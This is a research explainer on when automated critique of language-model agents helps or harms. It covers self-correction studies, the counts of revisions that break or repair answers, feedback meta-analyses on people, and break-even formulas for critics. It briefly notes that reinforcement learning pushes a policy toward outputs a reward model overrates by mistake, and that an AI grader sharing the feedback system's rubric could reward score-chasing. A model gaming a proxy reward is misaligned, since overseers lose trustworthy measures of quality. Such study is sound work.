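# When automated critique degrades the agent it is meant to improve

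## What automated critique is and how it could make an agent worse

In automated critique, an AI system judges its own work or another system's in order to improve it. A language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) writes an answer or some code. A second model, or the same one with a different instruction, then returns a verdict, a score or a written comment. Developers use these judgements to catch errors before a user sees them, to choose among drafts and to train new models. All of these uses assume that correction improves whatever receives it, but more than a third of the measured effects of feedback on people were negative.

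An AI system's policy is the rule that decides what it does next. In current systems the policy is usually a language model, and critique is meant to improve it. An agent is a policy that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine and seeing what they return. The critic is the model that does the judging.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of critique turning a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a school arithmetic problem: Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, so how much does Terry spend in 30 days? The model worked out a daily cost of $2.50 and correctly answered $75. The researchers then told it to review its answer and find problems with it. The model reported a mistake that did not exist, multiplied the daily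 cost by 15, the number of four-packs Terry needs, instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50. On a different problem, about gift bags for a party, the same instruction led the model to correct a real mistake. It had subtracted the absent guests twice to get $18, and it changed its answer to the correct $24.

GPT-3.5 both produced the answers and criticised them here. In self-refinement, one model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information, such as test results, search results or a known answer, during the process.

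### Three routes from critique to policy

The policy read the yogurt review as a comment while it was working. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a critic also runs during the task, estimating how likely the agent is to fail. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or leaves the action in place and adds a warning. Such a comment can disrupt a run that was going well, but the damage ends with the task because the comment doesn't change the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets.

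Critique can also be a score used to choose among finished outputs. One method tested in *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) generates eight solutions to a mathematics problem and keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Because the solutions aren't rewritten, a bad critic can't spoil a good one, but it can still select a bad solution over a good one.

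The third route is training, where a score or comment changes the agent's weights. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict the products of chemical reactions. After a first round of imitating a stronger model, the small model wrote eight worked answers per reaction and trained on those whose product matched the recorded one. A further round used pairs of right and wrong answers to make the right ones more probable. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 42.8% over these two rounds. Here a program judged the answers by exact comparison with a record, which is a very reliable check. When the judge is a fallible model, its mistakes can enter the weights and affect later tasks. Written comments can also change the weights, though *FBOS-RL* (2026) observes that most methods use them either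 as an aid while answering or as data to imitate, and rarely connect them to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use scores to train a model, called the policy. The policy produces outputs, a judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times. Training doesn't require examples of good answers, because the score can carry all the information about what counts as good. A program can compute that score for a board game or for code that comes with tests, but not for the helpfulness of a reply or the clarity of a summary.

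Reward models, which are trained to produce the score, fill that gap. Developers typically collect pairs of answers to the same request, have people or another model mark the better one, and train the reward model to give that one a higher score. It can then score far more outputs than people could read. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality developers care about, and training pushes the policy towards whatever raises it, including outputs that the reward model overrates by mistake. The scoring model in Bilal and colleagues' selection test is also a reward model, so the same kind of critic can be used in both the second and third routes.

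### Why checking looked like the easy part

In discussing self-refinement, Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer the first time. The usual reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. In one kind of logic puzzle, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding the values can take a long search, while checking a proposed set takes one pass through the formula. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the point to chains of deduction. A model has to discover a whole coherent sequence to produce a chain, but it only has to test whether the given steps are valid to check one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) adds a factual version,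 in which recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a version about taste, in which a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

Davidson and colleagues also tested the factual version by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, the models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also supports the conclusion that a model can be good at checking answers without being very good at producing them. It shows theoretically that a model whose own probabilities serve as the reward score can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

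In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the gap between checking a fact and stating it mostly closed as training went on. Models could neither state nor check a fact they had seen too rarely, and could usually do both once they had seen it often. A critic with the same knowledge as the policy therefore has something to add only between those two stages. The researchers also replaced some facts with new versions partway through training. The models switched to stating the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too, so a critic in that state would pass an outdated answer.

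Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only on tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. One of their examples is naming politicians born in New York, because a model can check each name separately. In the yogurt problem, however, checking the sum means more or less doing it again, with the same chance of making a mistake. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) reported results consistent with this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, for which they had five recent models revise their own answers. Revision turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of tasks on true-or-false logic puzzles, but in up to 13.25% on hard reasoning and expert-knowledge questions.

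A critic that resembles the policy is also less able to find the policy's errors. *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, first used one model as both prover and checker, in separate calls so that the checker did not see the prover's working context. The model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when an error comes from something the model does not know, the model's own feedback cannot supply the missing information.

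A critic can pass a wrong answer or raise a false alarm by objecting to a right one. The argument that checking is easy gives little indication of which mistake will be more common. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs written by AI models. In all 36 configurations, the programs accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. In the records analysed, most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything submitted for their task. If developers used such programs to select training data, they could repeatedly discard legitimate ways of solving a problem. False alarms also do more harm as a policy improves, because more of its answers are right and can be wrongly rejected.

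Finally, a model can be told exactly what is wrong and still fail to fix it. Finding the faults seems to have been much of the difficulty on *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models revise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to only 31.3% by its fifth turn when it had to find the faults itself, and to 75.8% when it received the marking criteria. But in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models exact reports of every rule their text still broke, such as a required word count, and allowed eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for the strongest.

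### The four outcomes of a revision

When a task has a right answer, a revision can keep a correct answer, replace it with a wrong one, correct a wrong answer, or leave it wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts these four outcomes for 29 open models revising their own answers. Two results, both for Meta's Llama models, show why the counts matter.

| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
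|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Only the two middle rows change the average, and they change it in opposite directions. The disruption rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. Both models recovered 35.0% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one disrupted 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one 5.4%. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right, which left few to disrupt. The larger model started at 89%. Whether revision improves accuracy depends on that starting point as well as on the two rates.

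An average that stays about the same is just as ambiguous. On the arithmetic problems, a model called OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, because the procedure never replaced an answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but revision had corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong.

### What a fair test needs

A test of critique must run the same tasks with and without it, so that each task falls into one of the four outcomes. Vasudev and colleagues do this for agents. The test must also give the critic only the information it would have in real use. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier method that consulted the known answer and stopped revising once the model was right, which made it impossible for a right answer to become wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this rule, but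 fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it.

A fair test of self-refinement also needs a first prompt that states the task's requirements clearly. An earlier study asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and reported that self-refinement raised the share of words included from 44.0% to 67.0%. The first prompt did not clearly say to use all the words, although the later feedback implied it. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and self-refinement then lowered the share to 75.1%.

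The amount of computation is harder to hold equal, because critique requires extra model calls that could have been used for more attempts. Bilal and colleagues' own method refines each of eight solutions through four rounds, then takes a majority vote. With a small model, it scored 58.0% on a standard mathematics set, against 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined solutions. But each round takes three calls per solution, so refinement makes 104 calls where the plain vote makes eight. The researchers tally the computation separately and argue that further sampling mostly repeats the same few lines of reasoning, but the comparison at eight solutions does not show what a hundred plain attempts would have scored.

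The control experimenters most easily forget is a plain second attempt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer even without a critic. Aneesh and colleagues measured this in their chemistry model by comparing a fresh attempt with a neutral request to review the answer, and with a message saying the answer was wrong, which they sent whether or not the answer was correct.

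| Second turn | Right to wrong, early in training | Wrong to right, early | Right to wrong, end of training | Wrong to right, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 41.8% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Neutral review | 5.7% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Told it is wrong | 31.0% | 6.3% | 32.3% | 6.4% |

Early in training, a fresh attempt lost 42% of the right answers but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, because about as many wrong answers became right. How harmful the critical message appears also depends on the control. It disrupted more than five times as many right answers as a neutral review did. Compared with a fresh attempt, it disrupted fewer right answers early in training and more at the end. At both stages it corrected little more than a third as many wrong answers as a fresh attempt did, so asking this model again was the better way to recover an error.

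Without such a control, a table of four outcomes includes some disruptions and recoveries that would have happened by chance on a second run without the critic. Stav and colleagues, for instance, compare revised answers only with first answers. They minimized randomness in word choice, which removes much of the noise, but their gains could still come partly from having the model work through the problem twice.

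## What experiments on people found

Psychologists tested feedback on people long before automated critics existed, by comparing a group that received it with a group that did not. In what they call a feedback intervention, an outside party tells someone how well they are performing a task, as with a school grade or a performance appraisal. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled the results of these experiments. Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

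This contradicted what most psychologists believed. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), traced the belief largely to two earlier researchers. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike argued that feedback should improve performance because feedback on success acts as a reward, which strengthens correct behaviour, and feedback on failure acts as a punishment, which discourages incorrect behaviour. In 1956 R. B. Ammons reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. Part of the evidence came from a mechanical device that showed students at once whether they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Sidney Pressey, who worked on the device, had reported that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in others, such as learning Russian vocabulary. Ammons mentioned only the improvement. In 1988 another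 group of researchers called the benefit of feedback "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

### The share of negative effects

Kluger and DeNisi screened about 3,000 papers and could use only 131. To qualify, a study needed a group that received feedback and no other treatment, and a comparison group that received no feedback. The 131 papers supplied 607 effects, based on 23,663 observations from over 12,000 participants, some of whom contributed more than one observation.

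The average effect size of feedback was 0.41. An effect size is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 means that a person in the middle of a group that received feedback would outscore about 66% of a group that did not. But the effects varied greatly, and more than 38% were below zero, meaning that the group that received feedback scored lower.

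That figure counts comparisons between groups, so it doesn't show how many individuals feedback harmed. A group whose average rose may still include people whose work got worse. Experimenters can count disruptions and recoveries separately for a language model but not for people, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt.

The harm was not confined to a single research programme. Mario Mikulincer, a psychologist who studied how people respond to repeated failure, accounted for 91 of the 607 effects. Without them the negative share falls to 33%, which implies that about two thirds of Mikulincer's effects were negative. The share was still 32% after Kluger and DeNisi applied all their exclusions.

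Chance could also push some results below zero, since a small study of helpful feedback will sometimes find harm by accident. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance could not explain the pattern, and a rough estimate, which is not theirs, shows why. The observed effects had a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.97. Sampling error, the accidental variation that comes from testing a limited number of people, accounts for about 0.09 of it:

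- Variance left for real differences between effects: 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88
- Standard deviation of the real effects: √0.88 ≈ 0.94
- Distance from the average effect down to zero: 0.41 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

In a normal distribution, about 33% of values lie more than 0.44 standard deviations below the mean, so on this estimate about a third of the true effects were negative. The same calculation without removing sampling error gives 34%, so sampling error has very little effect on the result. The estimate depends on the true effects following a normal distribution, which nobody has shown. It also describes the feedback that researchers chose to study, which may differ from what people usually get at school or work.

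### How feedback could make performance worse

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain why the effects varied so much. The theory rests on five assumptions. To illustrate them, suppose a trainee typist learns that they type 40 words a minute when the target is 50.

1. People regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard. What matters to the typist is the gap of ten words.
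2. These standards form a hierarchy. The typist has standards for details, such as which finger to use for each key, for the task as a whole, and for themselves, such as being good at their job.
3. Attention is limited, and only the gaps that receive attention affect behaviour.
4. Attention normally rests around the middle of the hierarchy, on the task.
5. Feedback moves attention, and it changes behaviour by doing so.

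The theory groups the mental processes involved into three levels. The lowest level, task learning, concerns how to carry out the details of the task. The middle level, task motivation, concerns how much effort to put in. The highest level covers processes that concern more than the task, including thoughts about the self. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would work less well the further it moved attention up this hierarchy.

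A person who notices a gap can respond in four ways. The typist can work towards 50 words a minute, lower the target to 45, reject the feedback because the timing seems wrong, or abandon the target. Kluger and DeNisi expected people to try harder when the target is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they can reach it. The gap can also be positive. A typist who learns they have reached 60 may set a higher target, or may relax and slow down.

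If trying harder doesn't close the gap, the typist's attention may move down to the details of the task, which could help them find a better technique. It may also move up to the self, which could leave them wondering whether they are suited to the job. Those thoughts use up mental resources that the task needs, and the accompanying emotions can interfere too. The damage should be greatest on complex tasks, which need those resources most. On a simple task, attention to the self may even help, as an audience can improve a performance that the performer finds easy.

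Feedback on the details of a task can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi noted in 1998 that earlier reviews had found cases where it harmed learning itself, both in tasks that require judgement and in physical skills. Their article deals mostly with motivation and leaves those cases aside, so attention to the self only partly explains the negative effects.

### Which feedback helped and which did not

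Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by looking for moderators, which are features of the feedback or the task associated with larger or smaller effects. These are some of the average effect sizes they found.

| Comparison | First case | Second case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedback supplied the correct solution / did not | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback was discouraging / was not | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback contained praise / did not | 0.09 | 0.34 |
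| Task was complex / was simple | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| A computer delivered the feedback / did not | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Discouraging feedback is the only case here with a negative average effect. Praise was associated with almost no benefit, which is harder to reconcile with the older view of feedback as reward. Feedback intervention theory can explain both results, because praise and destructive criticism each direct attention to the person. Giving the correct solution directs attention to the task and tells the recipient what to do. Computer delivery may have helped because it gives people less reason to think about how they appear to someone else. However, the experiments predate modern AI, so this result provides little evidence about programs that write their own criticism.

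Kluger and DeNisi found no reliable difference on average between the effects of reporting success and reporting failure on performance. This is consistent with the result for discouraging feedback, because feedback can report failure without being meant to discourage, as a mark of four out of ten does when given without comment. They suggest that people respond in two ways at once to the gap between feedback and standard. How pleasant the feedback feels depends on the direction of the gap, and pleasant feedback also brings more thoughts unrelated to the task. How aroused people become depends on the size of the gap in either direction, and a larger gap brings more thoughts about the task. The two responses may affect performance differently, in which case no simple rule would predict the effect of good or bad news.

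The widest difference in the table concerns task complexity. Feedback had almost no average effect on complex tasks, and it also worked less well when people found a task unfamiliar. Kluger and DeNisi note the irony that the people who probably need feedback most gain least from the usual kinds. But they had no theory that could sort tasks reliably, and could not say which features would make feedback work differently for playing tennis than for managing employees.

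These comparisons are weaker evidence than the individual experiments. Each experiment compared feedback with no feedback, but Kluger and DeNisi identified the features that seemed to change feedback's effect mostly by comparing one set of experiments with another, and those features overlap. For example, if computers were more likely than people to supply the correct solution, some of the apparent benefit of computer delivery could come from the solution. No one measured attention either. Kluger and DeNisi inferred what people attended to from the kind of feedback they received, so the results fit their theory but don't directly test its central mechanism. With only 131 usable papers, there was also little evidence for some combinations of feedback and task. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether the same features matter for language models, which have not been shown to have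 self-esteem to protect.

Kluger and DeNisi advised combining feedback with clear goals, which were associated with larger effects in their data. A goal gives recipients a standard that concerns the task and makes them less likely to pursue an unintended aim. Kluger and DeNisi also urged anyone introducing feedback to test whether it works.

### Later evidence from education

A later synthesis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), found fewer negative effects. It covered 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect size was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of those values came from studies that used music as a reward. An earlier analysis of such studies had reported two effect sizes above 10, and Wisniewski and colleagues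 could not work out how they were calculated.

The drop from 38% to 17% does not show that feedback has become safer. Wisniewski and colleagues covered only education, and half of the effects they analyzed came from work published by 1985. They also included the educational studies from Kluger and DeNisi's original data, so the two syntheses share some evidence.

The two meta-analyses also accepted different study designs. Kluger and DeNisi required a comparison group without feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues also accepted studies that tested the same learners before and after feedback, and learners often improve between two tests anyway. Their before-and-after studies had an average effect size of 0.63, while their studies with a control group averaged 0.42, almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41. Counting ordinary progress as an effect of feedback would also turn some negative results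 positive, though Wisniewski and colleagues do not report the share of negative results for each design.

Selective publication probably also hides some harm. When Wisniewski and colleagues plotted effects against study size, the journal articles formed a lopsided pattern, a common sign that weak or negative results are missing. Dissertations, which students submit regardless of their results, showed no such pattern, and their average effect size was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for journal articles.

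Where the synthesis can compare kinds of feedback, the amount of information made a large difference:

| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective: whether the answer is right, and what the right answer is | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information: corrective, plus help with monitoring one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that students gain most when they learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time. This extends Kluger and DeNisi's finding about correct solutions, but the highest average comes from only 42 effects, which varied widely.

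Feedback harmed motivation somewhat more often, with an average effect size of 0.33 and 21% of effects negative. In 86% of those negative cases, the feedback was a reward or punishment that carried little information. The same feedback can therefore affect a learner's test score and willingness to continue differently, and an experiment that measures only one may miss harm to the other.

Researchers still disagree about how much they can conclude from the pooled results. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 50 researchers from education, psychology and computer science, who agreed that explanations, hints and worked examples generally help more than a verdict alone. Evidence on praise remained mixed. Praise can increase motivation when it recognises effort or a good strategy, but it can reduce engagement when it implies that the learner has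 already reached the goal. In one study presented at the meeting, negative feedback made students feel threatened and less confident, and they did not use it. Some participants warned that the underlying studies may be too small or too dependent on their setting to support general rules. They called for a large randomised trial across several countries, with its analysis fixed in advance.

### When AI writes the feedback

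Several recent trials compare AI feedback with human feedback. Without a group that receives no feedback, they can show which source works better but not whether either does harm.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a randomized trial with 354 students on an introductory economics course. Each student wrote two essays, each with a first draft, feedback and a revision. The feedback came from 11 teaching assistants. For one of each student's essays, chosen at random, the teaching assistants received suggestions from a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They wrote the feedback for the other essay without AI.

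Essays improved by 23 percentage points after AI-assisted feedback and by 17 points after feedback from the teaching assistants alone. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that AI assistance had an advantage of about five points, an effect size of 0.50. The AI suggestions also led the assistants to write much more, an average of 286 words per essay compared with 157. The advantage could therefore come from the quality of the AI's suggestions, the greater amount of feedback, or both.

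A more serious problem with the scoring is that the language model that marked the essays used the same marking procedure as the system that suggested the feedback. If that procedure wrongly judged a point to be missing, a student could raise their score by following the feedback without improving the essay. Lu and colleagues asked an expert to mark 60 of the essays, and the model agreed with 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 judgements. That is reasonable overall accuracy, but it does not show whether the errors favoured essays revised in response to the feedback.

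After revising, the students also took an optional test, which people marked without knowing who had received which feedback. The AI-assisted feedback made no detectable difference to the scores. The analysis held the quality of the final essay constant, which could hide any learning that came from writing a better revision. But that hidden effect would be small, because the link Lu and colleagues found between essay quality and test scores predicts less than half a point more on the test for an essay that is five points better. Feedback can evidently improve a piece of work without making the student better at the next task. Meyer and colleagues also worry that students who rely on AI for guidance may stop practising the thinking it does for them.

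### Telling people that the feedback comes from AI

In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment at a large financial company in Asia. It was designed to separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of being told that feedback comes from an AI. The 265 participants were recent recruits to a call centre that collected overdue loan payments. Every day they made 100 calls and received an email about mistakes in five of the previous day's calls, with suggestions for what to say instead. Either an AI system or an experienced manager produced the feedback. The company told each employee that it came from the AI system or from a manager, independently of its real source, so about half of them were told the wrong source.

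The table gives the average amount each group collected per day, in local currency.

| Actual source | Source employees were told | Month before | Experiment month | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | AI | 9,401 | 11,212 | 1,811 |
| AI | Manager | 9,565 | 11,882 | 2,317 |
| Manager | AI | 9,614 | 9,994 | 380 |
| Manager | Manager | 9,579 | 10,489 | 910 |

Employees who received feedback written by AI collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's, but employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. Labeling the feedback as AI's reduced collections by roughly 500 a day whether AI or a manager had written it, so the loss is hard to attribute to the text.

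Tong and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to more thorough feedback. It flagged about 24 mistakes in an average email, compared with 11 for the managers, and made more suggestions for correcting each one. The company had limited the system to the number of calls a manager could review, so the difference did not come from reviewing more calls. In a pilot, the system had wrongly identified mistakes less than 1% of the time. The benefit therefore came from an unusually accurate critic that worked on a structured task and could draw on a stock of approved replies.

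In a survey, employees who believed they were receiving AI feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Both reactions fit feedback intervention theory. Distrust makes feedback easier to reject, and worry about their jobs moves employees' attention from the call to themselves. But the survey measured trust and worry, and Tong and colleagues call their analysis of how these affected performance only suggestive.

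All four groups collected more than in the previous month, but this does not show that all the feedback helped. The employees had been at the company for three months on average and were probably improving with practice. The study had no group without feedback, so the smallest gain, 380 a day, could have been larger or smaller than practice alone would have produced.

The loss from the AI label was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might give AI feedback to experienced staff and leave new recruits to human managers. That suggestion goes well beyond their data, because nobody in the experiment had worked at the company for more than seven months.

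In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers completed repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally to evaluation by AI than by a person.

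That seems to conflict with the call-centre result, but participants in the two experiments had different things at stake. The call-centre employees were on probation in a job they feared AI might take. An AI evaluation may feel less personal and still threaten someone's livelihood, so the claim that AI feedback draws less attention to the self is unlikely to hold everywhere. Dong and colleagues also see a danger in the calm reaction they found, because if workers don't object to harsh ratings from a machine, employers lose one of the ordinary checks on unfair treatment.

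### Who gains from AI feedback

An average benefit can also hide harm to one group of workers. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity*, a paper from the 57th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes a large randomised experiment with sales workers. An AI system that collected data on their behaviour and gave them feedback raised the productivity of the lowest-ranked workers and reduced that of the highest-ranked. The lowest-ranked sold more effectively and dealt with customers more efficiently. The highest-ranked became less productive largely because they dealt with customers less efficiently.

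New staff also gained most in a study of call-centre training at a financial services company. The company introduced an AI feedback tool in stages, so Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting. Calls became 10% shorter, and the reduction was larger for recent recruits, who spent less time putting customers on hold.

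The weakest performers do not always benefit most, however. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*, from the Fox School of Business, reports that Xueming Luo and Marco Qin found the largest gains among middle-ranked agents and smaller gains at both ends of the ranking. Feedback helps only workers who make mistakes it can correct and have enough skill to use it. The highest-ranked workers make the fewest mistakes and have the most good habits that feedback could disrupt.

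## The arithmetic of when critique pays

Whether an AI agent gains more from corrected mistakes than it loses in spoiled work comes down to simple arithmetic.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent working alone fails a share p of its tasks. With a critic, it recovers a share r of those failures but loses a share h of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The recovered tasks make up p·r of all tasks and the disrupted ones (1 − p)·h, so

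change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·h

Critique pays when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·h. Adding p·h to both sides gives p·(r + h) > h. Dividing by r + h then gives the threshold that Vasudev and colleagues use to decide whether an agent should have a critic at all:

p > h / (r + h)

Zhang notes that when a model is already accurate, even a low disruption rate can cancel a much higher recovery rate. Suppose critique recovers 35% of failures and disrupts 5% of successes. It then improves the success rate only if the agent fails more than 12.5% of the time. An agent that fails 20% of the time gains three percentage points, and one that fails 10% of the time loses one.

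Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the formula for the change is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any critic and any set of tasks run both with and without critique. Reitich also shows how steeply the requirement rises with accuracy. At 75% accuracy there are three successes for every failure, so the recovery rate must be more than three times the disruption rate. At 95% it must be more than 19 times as high. An agent that accurate does worse overall if critique disrupts more than about 5% of its successes, even if critique fixes all its failures.

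In one of Reitich's experiments, two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama changed 32 answers from wrong to right and 114 from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral changed 263 answers from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A worked solution is not quite a critique, but the effect of a critique on accuracy can be calculated the same way.

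In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich notes that these totals alone are consistent with eight disruptions and no recoveries, 17 disruptions and nine recoveries, or anything in between.

### What the critic does and what the agent does

The recovery and disruption rates each combine something the critic does with something the agent does in response. To recover a failure, the critic has to catch the error and the agent has to repair it. To disrupt a success, the critic has to raise a false alarm and the agent has to break the work in response. If the agent leaves alone whatever the critic does not flag, then

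r = share of errors caught × share of those repaired

h = share of good work wrongly flagged × share of that broken

If a critic catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good work, and half of the flagged items in each group change outcome, then r is 45%, h is 5% and the threshold is a failure rate of 10%. The table shows this critic's effect on three agents, as a share of all tasks.

| | Agent 80% accurate | Agent 90% accurate | Agent 95% accurate |
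|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors flagged | 18% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Good work flagged | 8% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Gain from repairs | 9 points | 4.5 points | 2.25 points |
| Loss from breakage | 4 points | 4.5 points | 4.75 points |
| Net change | +5 points | 0 | −2.5 points |

The critic is equally good in all three columns, but only half of its flags are correct with the 90% agent, and fewer than a third with the 95% agent, because better agents produce more correct work that it can flag by mistake. For the 95% agent, catching every error would reduce the loss only from 2.5 points to 2.25, while halving the false alarms would nearly eliminate the loss.

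*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives the same condition for a single flag. Acting on flags repairs more than it breaks when the share of flags that are correct exceeds D/(R + D), where R is the share of flagged errors that the agent repairs and D is the share of wrongly flagged work that it breaks. In the example, R and D are both one half, so more than half of the flags must be correct.

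Hegde tested this on Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model that solved 27.8% of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. A separate program checked each solution for signs of error, such as false equations, and flagged 540 for a second attempt. Of those, 473 (87.6%) were wrong. The second attempts repaired only 12.3% of the wrong solutions and broke 74.6% of the right ones, so 85.9% of the flags had to be correct just to break even. The net gain was eight questions, too few to distinguish from chance.

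Hegde estimates that a perfect detector that raised the same number of flags would have gained about 66 questions, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate would have gained as much with the same detector. These estimates assume that the errors the detector missed could be repaired as often as the ones it caught, which Hegde acknowledges may be false.

*Detection Is Not Enough* concludes that repair is the open problem, whereas *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) calls detection the bottleneck. The two conclusions are compatible because the critiques give the model different information. In the chemistry system, the model receives the correct reference value when it rewrites a wrong claim. For claims about molecular formulas, 22% were wrong at first, the checker caught 82% of those, and 97% of the caught ones ended up right. With almost no correct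 claims made wrong, these rates predict that 4.5% of claims stay wrong, and the observed figure was about 4%. Nearly all of the predicted errors are ones the checker missed. The model in *Detection Is Not Enough* was told what kind of mistake it had probably made but not the answer, so it more or less had to solve the problem again.

### Errors that the critic and the agent share

A critic that resembles the agent tends to miss the errors they share, and testing it on another system's errors would not reveal this. Suppose half of the 90% agent's errors are shared, and the critic misses all of them but still catches 90% of the rest. Its catch rate falls to 45% and r falls to 22.5%, while the false alarm rate stays the same. The threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, and the critic that previously had no net effect now lowers accuracy by 2.25 points.

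Shared errors can also make repair less likely, because whatever misled the agent on its first attempt may mislead it again.

Hegde's experiment shows how such errors get past a check. In 67% of the failures, every equation was true, and a common cause was a wrong plan carried out correctly. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest. The model began by multiplying 16 by three, which the problem gives no reason to do, but made no arithmetic mistakes after that. The detector flagged only 12% of these wrong-plan solutions, compared with 18% of correct solutions.

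Hegde then looked beyond the written solution with a program that changed one number in the question, worked out what the model's written method would now give, and compared the result with the model's answer to the changed question. A mismatch suggested an error. This test caught 81% of the solutions with wrong plans or misread questions, but it also rejected 45.5% of correct solutions. When the model applied the same wrong method to both versions, the two results agreed and the error passed. That helps explain why the test missed 40 of 180 wrong-plan solutions, the highest miss rate for any type of error.

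### Repeated rounds

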